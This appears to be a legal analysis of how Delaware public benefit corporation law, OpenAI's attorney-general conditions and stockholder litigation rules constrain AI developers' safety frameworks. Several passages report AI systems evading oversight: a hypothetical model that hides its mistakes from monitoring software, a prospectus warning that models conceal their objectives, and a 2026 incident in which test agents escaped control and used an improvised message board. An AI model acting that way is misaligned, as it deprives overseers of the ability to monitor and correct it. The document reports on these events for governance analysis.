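A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. (Their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, advised Anthropic on its public offering, and Simmerman helped design the Long-Term Benefit Trust.) The stockholders who brought the case were seeking more money rather than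 more public benefit.

MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025 and was about to breach the terms of its debt. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) recounts that two of MPower's lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its stock, offered financing that would let them convert debt into nearly 85% of the company. Three independent directors formed a committee, hired their own lawyers and financial adviser, had the adviser look for better offers, and approved the deal. Other stockholders, whose combined stake could fall from 74.5% to 15%, sued the directors.

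Under *Revlon*, a 1986 ruling, directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because they must balance other interests and so cannot pursue price alone. He left open whether courts should still examine a sale of control more closely than other decisions. He dismissed the suit because the stockholders had not overcome the safe harbor.

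The stockholders had conceded that the committee members had no conflict, and their argument that the committee was uninformed concerned only its search for a better price. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the complaint used the words "public benefit" once, to describe what kind of company MPower was. Cook read the "sound judgment" condition as a test for waste, meaning a deal that gives the company essentially nothing in return, and MPower had received the cash it needed.

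Cook's reasoning about information could seriously hinder anyone who challenges a weakened safety framework. As Sidley reads the ruling, plaintiffs must allege that directors failed to inform themselves about any of the three interests. Morrison Foerster observes that directors might then defend themselves by showing that they had considered just one. On that reading, a board that studied in detail how much revenue a looser framework would bring, but never asked who might get hurt, would count as informed, and the duty to balance would be nearly meaningless. A later judge could avoid this result, since MPower's stockholders had ignored the other two interests and Cook did not have to decide what happens when directors ignore them.

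No Delaware court is known to have found directors in breach of the balancing duty.

### Two votes at one company

Elm, a fictional AI developer, is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose charter names the safe development of AI as its public benefit. Its framework requires eight weeks of outside testing before each release. A rival releases a stronger agent after much less testing, and Elm's sales staff report that large customers are leaving. The safety staff tell the board that a shorter test would miss some dangerous behavior, though probably not the worst. After a long discussion, the directors cut the testing period to three weeks.

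A stockholder who considered this reckless would argue that the directors had sacrificed the public's interests. The directors would answer that they had heard from the safety staff, had nothing at stake beyond their shares, and believed that a careful company without customers could do little for safety. The safe harbor requires only that some sensible people would agree with them, even though many would not. If the directors had skipped the safety briefing, the stockholder could more easily show they were uninformed, but Section 365(c) and an exculpation clause would together still spare them from paying damages.

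In October, testers find that Elm's next model sometimes hides its mistakes from the software that monitors it. The chief financial officer estimates that a 90-day delay would cost $2 billion in revenue, and the directors delay the release anyway. This time a stockholder sues over the lost money. The same safe harbor protects the directors because they knew the cost and the law required them to weigh other factors too.

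Sharma recommends that before a board approves any launch, it have its chief financial officer model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue, the obligations to customers, and the effect on cash and pay. Sharma wants to find out whether the company could afford to use its own safeguards, but the exercise would also be good evidence that directors informed themselves.

In March, Elm's directors voted to put competition ahead of safety, and in October they voted to put safety ahead of revenue. They would very likely win a lawsuit over either vote. No one could have predicted either vote from Elm's status as a public benefit corporation.

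### The same votes at an ordinary corporation

Directors of an ordinary corporation would probably win both cases too, but they would have to justify the October vote differently. The leading decision on how far such directors must consider harm to others concerns Meta.

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, sued the company's directors, two of its officers and its controlling stockholder, Mark Zuckerberg. He argued that most stockholders own shares across the whole market, so directors should not raise one company's profits in ways that damage the wider economy. He took his examples from press reports based on leaked documents. According to one, Meta knew that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls and did nothing, because young users were vital to its revenue. He also pointed out that Meta spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021, while its board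 highlighted $5 billion of spending on safety.

Laster (2024) dismissed the suit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company, so they need not give up profitable conduct merely because it costs the rest of the economy more than the company gains. But they can and should consider effects on society that bear on the company's long-term value, since a business that keeps causing serious harm may become a "pariah". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the result unsurprising but criticizes Laster's broad wording for casting doubt on what boards may choose to do.

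An ordinary board could therefore delay a model and record that a disaster would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. That justification is harder to use when the danger would fall almost entirely on outsiders. Elm's board could write that it was giving up $2 billion for the public's sake and expected stockholders never to benefit, but an ordinary board that wrote this would be inviting a claim.

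Laster thinks corporate law is the wrong tool for preventing harm to outsiders and that statutes and regulations do it better. He added that companies may write other duties into their charters, and gave public benefit corporation law as an example.

In another of his examples, a more forceful one, a charter restricts the company's purpose, and a plaintiff can ask a court to declare acts outside that purpose void. A developer that wanted its directors to answer for loosening a framework could try a similar charter provision that denied the company the power to release a model above a stated threshold. The directors could not remove this limit on their own. PBC status does not include such a limit.

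### Cover, records and injunctions

Many supporters of the public benefit corporation never expected it to produce lawsuits. They value it because directors under pressure from investors can point to a legal duty to consider people other than investors.

That protection is strongest when someone tries to buy the company. Morrison Foerster reports that some practitioners call PBC status a "sweet pill", a play on the poison pill, because the board can turn down a higher bid from a buyer that does not support the company's mission. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. He says Elon Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. A buyer could likewise acquire an AI developer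 and discard its safety framework, but if the developer were a PBC, its directors would be free to refuse the offer.

The duty also affects what directors write down. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to show in their minutes, which stockholders can request, that they considered each of the three interests. If Elm's minutes for March did not mention the people a poorly tested agent might harm, a stockholder could use the omission against the board, and directors who know this will at least ask who might be harmed.

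Stockholders might also seek an injunction, since exculpation protects directors only from paying damages. A stockholder who learned that an uninformed board had cut the tests, and who held enough stock to sue over the balancing duty, could ask a judge to suspend the change until the directors had considered the public. An injunction would be more useful than damages if it came before the release. But stockholders rarely hear of such a vote in time, and the order would probably require only a better process, after which the directors could approve the same change again. No court is known to have issued such an injunction.

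Directors can also cite the public benefit to justify weakening a framework. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes when public benefit conflicts with profit. She also described a Silicon Valley bubble of people who really think their work is good for humanity. Directors who believe this can loosen a safeguard in the sincere belief that doing so serves humanity, and a court would have no reason to doubt their good faith.

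Giving the guardians of a company's mission more power may not solve the problem. Fortune (2026) describes a paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that such guardians hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended. The risk is named after the ice cream company, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission.

### The statement to stockholders

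Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board has set, the standards it has adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

Section 366 is as close as PBC law comes to requiring a board to adopt a safety framework. The board has to adopt standards of some kind, and a company that exists to develop AI responsibly could sensibly use its framework's thresholds and testing rules. The directors would then have to report facts about the company's performance against them. But section 366 would also let them choose easier standards, such as how many safety papers the company published.

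A company can revise its AI safety framework several times in the two years between statements. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. Section 366 does not require a company to explain a change in its standards.

Only stockholders are entitled to the statement. A company can choose to require more in its charter or bylaws, such as publishing the statement, issuing it more often, or using an outside standard or certification. The PBC sections set no penalty for failing to produce the statement. They also do not require anyone to file it with the state, which makes it hard for outsiders to find out how many PBCs comply. Morrison Foerster tells boards to treat the statement as a legal obligation, not a marketing exercise. A listed company has another reason to be careful, since investors could sue over a false claim in it.

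### Which developers are PBCs

Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI's operating company, are the two leading developers organized as public benefit corporations (PBCs). A special rule also requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission on safety matters. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are ordinary corporations. Few PBCs are publicly traded, and those that were before Anthropic's offering, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, so courts and investors have little experience of how a very large one behaves.

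In its account of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic explained that PBC status gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh the wider effects of a decision, such as whether to deploy a particular model. It added that the status does not align directors' incentives with the public's interests or make directors directly accountable to anyone but stockholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic created the Trust to supply that accountability. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that the founders believe safety and commercial success go together, which may lead them to see fewer conflicts than their critics do between the three interests a PBC's directors must balance.

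The registration statement presents the balance to investors as a requirement and the Trust as a way to help meet it. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the listed risks include a governance structure that may make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights a warning relevant to the safe harbor. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. Directors could then read every available test result, and so be informed in the legal sense, but still know very little about the model they were releasing.

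Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust fills the gap. He concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

A company can also stop being a PBC. The current statute requires no special vote, so an ordinary charter amendment is enough unless the charter requires more. At Anthropic, a single share that the founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The founders could therefore supply the stockholder majority, but the board would have to propose the amendment first, and the Trust fills most of the board's seats.

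Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, has already given up a similar status. It began in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, and CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had dropped the status by May 2024, more than a year before the public learned of the change.

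## What do the attorneys general's conditions add at OpenAI?

The conditions bar the directors of OpenAI's operating company from weighing profit when they decide safety questions, and let a committee of the nonprofit halt a release. OpenAI has not published the contract that determines whether that committee must also approve changes to the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It later set up a commercial subsidiary that it controlled. In December 2024 it proposed handing the business to a new public benefit corporation and leaving the nonprofit to run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, pressed for changes, and OpenAI completed a revised plan on October 28, 2025.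 The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. It also received about 26% of the company's equity, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by a coalition of advocacy groups and a former OpenAI employee.

The attorneys general attached 20 conditions to their decision not to object. California's are in a memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General (2025) and the nonprofit. Delaware's are in a Statement of No Objection. The main Delaware conditions, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), closely match California's. Paragraph numbers below refer to the California memorandum.

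### A board that may consider only the mission

Paragraph 8 requires the company's charter to include a clause on safety and security issues. On these issues, the board may consider only the mission, and the clause expressly bars it from considering stockholders' financial interests. On other matters, OpenAI's directors balance three interests under section 365, as the directors of any PBC do. The clause relies on section 141(a), which lets a charter limit what a board may do.

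The directors of the fictional company Elm could shorten their testing period because customers were leaving. If OpenAI's board voted on a proposal to shorten the tests in the Preparedness Framework, its directors could not lawfully rely on that reason, and minutes recording it would be strong evidence against them. The safe harbor in section 365 probably would not protect directors who weighed an interest they were required by their charter to ignore. If they did so knowingly, a court could find bad faith, which exculpation does not cover. No court is known to have ruled on such a charter clause.

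Directors could still defend a shorter test by saying that losing ground to a less careful rival would be worse for humanity. The mission is broad enough to allow this argument, and the OpenAI Charter, which the company must follow, lists technical leadership as well as long-term safety among its principles. A judge would find it hard to tell whether the directors believed the argument or were thinking about revenue. However, OpenAI also promises in the Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. Not For Private Gain observes that this promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the company.

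A larger gap is that paragraph 8 covers the company's board and the members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) but does not mention executives, who decide on changes to the Preparedness Framework. Sam Altman is both chief executive and a director. Under the memorandum's wording, he must consider only the mission if the board reviews a loosened framework, but perhaps not when he approves it as chief executive. In its later assessment, Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the duty as falling on the whole company whenever it makes safety decisions. If the narrower reading is right, most changes to the framework fall outside the rule because management decides on them.

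The company's directors cannot remove the clause on their own, because it is in the public benefit article of the charter, and paragraph 7 requires the nonprofit's written approval for any amendment to that article.

### What the committee can stop

Under paragraph 9, the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit, not the company. The nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The attorney general must promptly receive the contract and any material amendment.

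Paragraph 10 bars the committee's chair from sitting on the company's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend all the company's board and committee meetings. He receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety. These rights are useful only if managers inform the directors. At Blue Bell, an observer with the same rights would have learned as little about listeria as the board did.

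Paragraph 11 is the strongest of the three. It allows the committee to require mitigations and even halt a release "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it. If executives loosened a threshold until a dangerous model passed, the committee could therefore still block its release. But loosening the threshold would matter, because part-time directors are less likely to scrutinize a model that its developers have reported as within limits.

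The nonprofit must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum does not specify how far in advance, and it gives the attorney general no veto. Paragraph 19 requires at least 21 days' notice for some other changes, such as a new mission or weaker rights for the Class N shares. Neither provision requires notice of a change to the Preparedness Framework.

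### Must the committee approve a change to the framework?

The wording of paragraph 9 somewhat supports the view that it must. It describes the committee's work as overseeing OpenAI's "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models, and the Preparedness Framework is the main description of those processes. The approval right also applies to the company's "actions", not just its releases. Since paragraph 11 already deals with releases, paragraph 9 presumably covers something more.

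But the right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and that practice looks more limited. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing major releases, with the authority to delay one until safety concerns were resolved. Two months later, in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave the committee "oversight" of its leadership's decisions about safeguards. OpenAI used the same word in May 2026, seven months after the memorandum, for the committee's role in updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI would probably have mentioned a right to approve those updates there if the committee had one.

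The word "effective" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that nothing happens until the committee agrees, or only that the committee can block whatever it notices in time. The first reading would put a change to the framework on the top rung of the ladder described earlier, because it would need the consent of a body outside the company, while the second would leave it on the third rung.

The contract would probably settle the matter, and so might the nonprofit board's written consent of September 15, 2024, which set out the committee's authority. Neither document is public. The better reading of the public texts is that the committee could stop a change it objected to, but executives need not wait for its vote. That is an inference from OpenAI's choice of words, and the contract could contradict it.

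Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would update the Preparedness Framework because of the July incident and the possible Critical capabilities of its model Astra.

### Who can enforce the conditions

| Condition | What the nonprofit can do | What an attorney general can do |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors consider only the mission on safety (8) | Remove directors who weigh profit; refuse to let the company drop the clause | Sue if the clause disappears, or if the nonprofit's directors breach their own duties by tolerating violations |
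| SSC has an approval right by contract (9) | Sue the company on the contract | Insist that the contract exist, and read it |
| SSC's chair stays off the company's board and can observe it (10) | Choose the chair; demand access | Go to court over a breach |
| SSC can require mitigations or halt a release (11) | Give the order; replace company directors who defy it | Challenge the nonprofit's directors if the committee holds back for commercial reasons |
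| Advance notice of changes to the SSC's authority (11) | Must give the notice | Go to court if no notice comes |

The California memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit. The operating company is not itself a party, so California would ordinarily enforce the conditions against the nonprofit, which would then have to use its control over the company. Under paragraph 24, any dispute goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and California would probably ask for an order to comply.

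Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, can also sue if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission, even if they have not broken any of the conditions. She can do so because she represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits under Delaware law, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Her power partly fills a gap that section 365 leaves at other PBCs, where nobody can enforce the balancing duty on behalf of outsiders.

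Both offices also have ways to get information about OpenAI. The company's senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

### How the committee and the states have used their powers

Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. In May 2026 he testified, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its questions before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and that he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain treats this testimony as evidence that OpenAI is complying with paragraph 11. The testimony is good evidence that the committee does more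 than listen to presentations, but some or all of the delays may have come before the attorneys general's conditions, because the committee dates from May 2024 and the coalition doesn't say when the delays happened.

Much less is known about the committee's part in the July 2026 incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists isolating the main model's weights and delaying training runs among the company's responses, but does not attribute either step to the committee. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation. Whether the committee knew of earlier escapes is not public. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. The committee is unlikely to have understood the warning if those leaders did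 not.

OpenAI also never planned to release the main model involved, and the attack took place during internal testing, so the committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented it. The committee probably could have prevented it by requiring mitigations, since paragraph 9 covers development as well as deployment, but a committee that mostly reviews models before release might never have considered this one.

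Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, later wrote to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the way the company handled their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The researchers and OpenAI may well disagree about the reasons for the dismissals. But the committee's part-time directors depend on safety staff for much of what they know, so they have a reason to look into the complaint even if the dismissals were justified. No reply is known.

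The states have been more visible. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). California went further in November and sued both the company and the Foundation. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) describes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which is a claim for breach of the memorandum. The unfair-competition claim has an advantage for the state because it carries a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

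The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. The number of these incidents the committee had heard about would be a good test of whether paragraph 10 works. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major lab has identified.

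### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Paragraph 14 required OpenAI to have a second such director within a year. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that Not For Private Gain describes as a significant OpenAI customer.

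In September, the OpenAI Foundation announced the second separate director, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021. He would join the foundation's board and the SSC, but would be only a nonvoting observer on the company's board. This satisfies Delaware's version of the condition. California's version refers to "one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which a strict reader could take to mean someone already on the board in 2025, though the coalition does not read it that way.

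In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano, the new director, writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He adds that he does not endorse the company's practices by joining. He was plainly not chosen to reassure investors, but he has only one vote. In November 2025 the committee had three members besides Kolter. All three must have sat on both boards, since Kolter was the only exception. If they are still members, company directors hold three of the committee's five seats.

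Directors on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, taught by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The nonprofit's finances may also give the committee a reason to favor speed. The Foundation holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias decisions about releases.

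The committee also appears to have no staff of its own. By September the coalition had found no public sign of a full-time team. Paragraph 13 requires the company to supply, free of charge, the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit board's judgment prevails if the two disagree. The Foundation could therefore insist on such a team for the committee.

### Too weak, or too free?

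Not For Private Gain concluded in 2025 that the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original proposal, and it called the committee's approval rights the most important improvement. It regretted that the mission-only rule did not extend to matters such as lobbying. In September 2026 it was more critical, rating OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 8 and arguing that the July incident called the company's priorities into question. The accident is a fair reason for an inquiry, but it does not show whether the directors voted or what they considered if they did.

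The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, who wrote the paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk" with Idan Reiter, worries instead that the directors have too much freedom. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that they are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". In November of that year the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him. The directors most concerned about safety then lost their seats. Fried fears that directors whom investors cannot restrain, if not the present ones then their successors, may again do something drastic that hurts both the investors and the mission.

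The coalition fears that the directors will use their powers too little, while Fried fears that nothing will stop them from using those powers badly. Both could be right at different times. Fried's comparison with 2023 leaves out some new restraints. Stockholders can now remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, so directors who are too cautious for investors risk losing their seats. The attorneys general can also sue over specific promises, which puts pressure on directors who are not cautious enough. Neither restraint gives anyone outside OpenAI a vote on the text of the Preparedness Framework.

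The conditions may not last in their present form. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). If the structure depresses the price, Fried would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing. Under paragraph 27, the California memorandum can end only if both parties consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot end it alone, but a future attorney general could agree to end it.

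## Can stockholders of a private AI developer enforce these duties?

Delaware leaves the enforcement of directors' duties mostly to stockholders, and few stockholders of a private AI developer have both the means and a reason to sue over safety. A stockholder needs only one share to bring an oversight claim, but needs 2% of the shares to claim that the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) failed to balance the public's interests. At the largest private developers, 2% is worth billions of dollars. When Anthropic listed its stock in November 2026, the stake needed for a balancing claim against its directors fell to $2 million.

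Fir is a fictional private developer organized as a Delaware PBC. It is worth $965 billion, the valuation Anthropic (2026) announced for its own funding round in May. In June, Fir's directors vote to loosen a threshold in the company's safety framework. An engineer at Fir thinks the change is reckless and wants a court to review it.

### Who owns the stock, and what a suit would bring them

Founders usually own much of a private developer's stock, but they would probably also be the defendants in a suit. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offering price of $83, each holding was worth almost $20 billion.

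Employees know the most about safety, but many of them own options or promises of future stock, which don't make them stockholders until the company issues the shares. Employees also have the most to lose by suing, and may fear for their jobs or equity. In May 2024 OpenAI released former staff from exit agreements that had put their vested equity at risk if they criticized the company.

Venture funds often get information by contract, and sometimes a board seat, so they can complain in private. They also need founders' goodwill to invest in future deals. People who invest through an intermediary fund generally own a share of the fund rather than the developer's stock, so they can't sue as the developer's stockholders.

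The last large group of stockholders is business partners. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4% after the offering. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) mentions a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, presumably measured differently. Both companies hold non-voting shares, but a stockholder doesn't need a vote to bring a derivative suit.

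Anthropic's corporate stockholders have little reason to sue over safety. Google sells competing models, and Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Five of the seven companies that bought non-voting stock alongside the offering already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, and a supplier earns less if its customer slows down. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any of them has put pressure on Anthropic.

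None of these holders has much financial incentive to sue, because the proceeds of a derivative suit go to the company. Suppose a suit brought Fir $237.5 million, as much as Boeing received in its 2021 settlement. If the engineer owned $500,000 of stock, her shares would gain about $123 in value before legal fees. A fund with $1 billion of stock would gain about $246,000. The lawyers, who usually work for a share of the recovery, would gain far more than either.

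### Owning the stock at the right time

Section 327 of the Delaware corporation law requires a derivative plaintiff to have owned stock when the alleged wrong took place, unless she inherited it or otherwise received it by operation of law. Fir's engineer can challenge the June vote if she turned her options into shares in March, but not if she did so in July, even though she had worked there for years.

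She must also remain a stockholder until the case ends. Employees of private companies often sell stock to investors in sales the company arranges, and an engineer who sold all her shares this way could no longer pursue her suit. She could avoid this by keeping a few shares. If another company bought Fir outright, she could not keep any shares and would lose the right to continue the suit, as Massey's stockholders did.

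The timing rule also prevents people who first bought Anthropic stock on November 19, 2026, the day it began trading, from bringing a derivative suit over the board's approval of version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy in February or version 3.4 in July. They can sue over what directors do, or fail to do, from November 19 on.

### What the engineer may have signed away

Private companies often ask employees to give up the right to inspect corporate records in return for stock. Daniel Grove acquired stock in the e-cigarette maker Juul through options, under an agreement that waived his inspection rights until the company went public. He asked for records under California law, since Juul had its headquarters in San Francisco. In *Juul Labs v. Grove* (2020), Vice Chancellor Laster held that Delaware law alone governs a stockholder's right to inspect a Delaware company's records. He didn't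 have to decide whether the waiver was valid.

A promise not to sue at all raises a harder problem, which Laster considered in *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023). Venture funds that had invested in Fugue, a cloud security company, had promised not to challenge a sale of the company that met certain conditions. They sued after the sale, alleging that insiders had issued themselves cheap stock beforehand.

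Laster held that stockholders can promise not to sue if the promise is narrow and reasonable. He considered whether they had consented, understood the clause, and had the bargaining power to refuse it. The funds were experienced investors who had agreed to a clause about a particular kind of deal. But he also held that no such promise can protect directors who intentionally harm the company, and he let the suit continue.

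The engineer is in a better position than the funds on nearly every point. She signed a standard form, probably with no chance to negotiate, and a general promise never to sue the directors would not be narrow. An oversight claim also requires bad faith, which is close to the intentional wrongdoing that Laster said a promise can't excuse. The inspection waiver threatens her more because it could stop her from finding evidence of bad faith.

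### What the company has to show her

Unless the engineer has signed a waiver, section 220 lets her inspect corporate records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible misconduct. She needs a credible basis for her suspicion, which is a low standard. A published framework may help her meet it, because she can point to the difference if the company's risk report describes weaker protections than the framework requires.

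Until 2025, a judge could order a company to produce emails when its formal records did not contain the information the stockholder needed. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which Delaware enacted that March, made this much harder. Section 220 now lists the records a stockholder can demand, including the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received "in connection with actions taken" by the board or a committee. The list also covers the charter, the bylaws, recent annual financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires.

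A company that kept no minutes may have to produce the nearest equivalent. A stockholder who wants anything more, such as managers' messages, must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

What the engineer can read therefore depends on how Fir changed its framework. The table shows what she could read under the law's new wording for four ways Fir might have made the change, assuming she has a proper purpose. Courts have issued few rulings on that wording so far.

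| How the company changed its framework | What a stockholder could probably inspect |
|---|---|
| The board voted on the new text | The minutes, the resolution, and the draft and memos that directors received |
| A board committee reviewed the change and let it stand | The minutes, and the committee's papers if its review counts as an "action" |
| Managers told the board, which did not vote | The minutes, but perhaps not the slides |
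| The chief executive changed it and told no director | Minutes that never mention the change |

A board vote on the framework creates many more records for a stockholder to read, so a cautious company has a reason to leave the framework to management. But this also puts directors at risk, because minutes that never mention safety would support a claim that the board had no reporting system, as the minutes did at Teligent.

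Section 220 covers the company's own board and committees. An OpenAI stockholder therefore probably could not demand the minutes of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee unless the company's directors had also received them. By the same reasoning, an Anthropic stockholder could inspect the Long-Term Benefit Trust's advice on a new version of the framework if the directors had it before them when they voted, but could not inspect the trustees' own deliberations.

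Stockholders of an energy company challenged SB 21 under Delaware's constitution, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the law in early 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The case concerned the law's protections for deals with insiders, which also apply to earlier deals, not its inspection rules. Even so, stockholders who want their former access to emails restored will now have to ask the legislature.

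### Asking the board first

The claim belongs to Fir, so its directors normally decide whether to bring it. The engineer must either ask them to sue or show that asking would be futile. If she asks, she concedes that they are fit to decide, and a court will usually respect their refusal. Nearly all plaintiffs therefore argue futility.

The Delaware Supreme Court set out the current test in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). A judge goes through the board one director at a time and looks for any of three disqualifying facts:

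1. The director received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct.
2. The director faces a substantial likelihood of liability on one of the claims.
3. The director lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability.

The suit can go ahead if at least half of the directors are disqualified. If the charter has an exculpation clause, showing that directors were careless doesn't help the plaintiff establish the second ground for disqualification, because the directors would not have to pay damages for carelessness.

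The dispute began when Facebook planned to issue non-voting shares so that Mark Zuckerberg could give away most of his stock and still control the company. Stockholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017 after spending more than $20 million on its defense. It then paid $68.7 million toward the stockholders' legal fees. A pension fund sued to make the directors repay both sums. The fund lost because it had not first asked the board to bring the claim and could not show that enough directors were disqualified from considering such a request.

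The fund challenged the independence of several directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. It cited Netflix's business with Facebook and his sympathy for founders who keep control, but the court found this insufficient. Hastings now holds one of the Trust's seats on Anthropic's board, according to loops.

The test would be hard to meet at Anthropic. A full board has seven directors, so a plaintiff would have to disqualify four. Dario and Daniela Amodei are brother and sister, and a judge might well accept that neither could fairly decide whether to sue the other. But the Trust elects four of the seven, so a plaintiff who disqualified the other three would still have to disqualify one of the Trust's. Having the Trust elect directors is supposed to keep them independent of the founders, but it also makes it harder for a stockholder to pursue a claim without the board's approval.

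A plaintiff with an oversight claim can sometimes avoid this by accusing the whole board of ignoring the same warning. The pension funds tried that without success in the 2026 Boeing case. Even when that argument succeeds, the company can appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate the claim and ask the court to dismiss it.

A balancing claim is even harder to bring. PBC law generally spares directors without a conflict from paying damages for a failure to balance, so they would seldom face a substantial likelihood of liability. The engineer would do better to frame the claim as her own and ask for an order against the change. A direct suit doesn't require her to approach the board, but section 367 would then be an obstacle.

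### The 2% rule

Section 367 of the Delaware corporation law limits who can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need the lesser of 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million. The rule applies to both direct and derivative suits.

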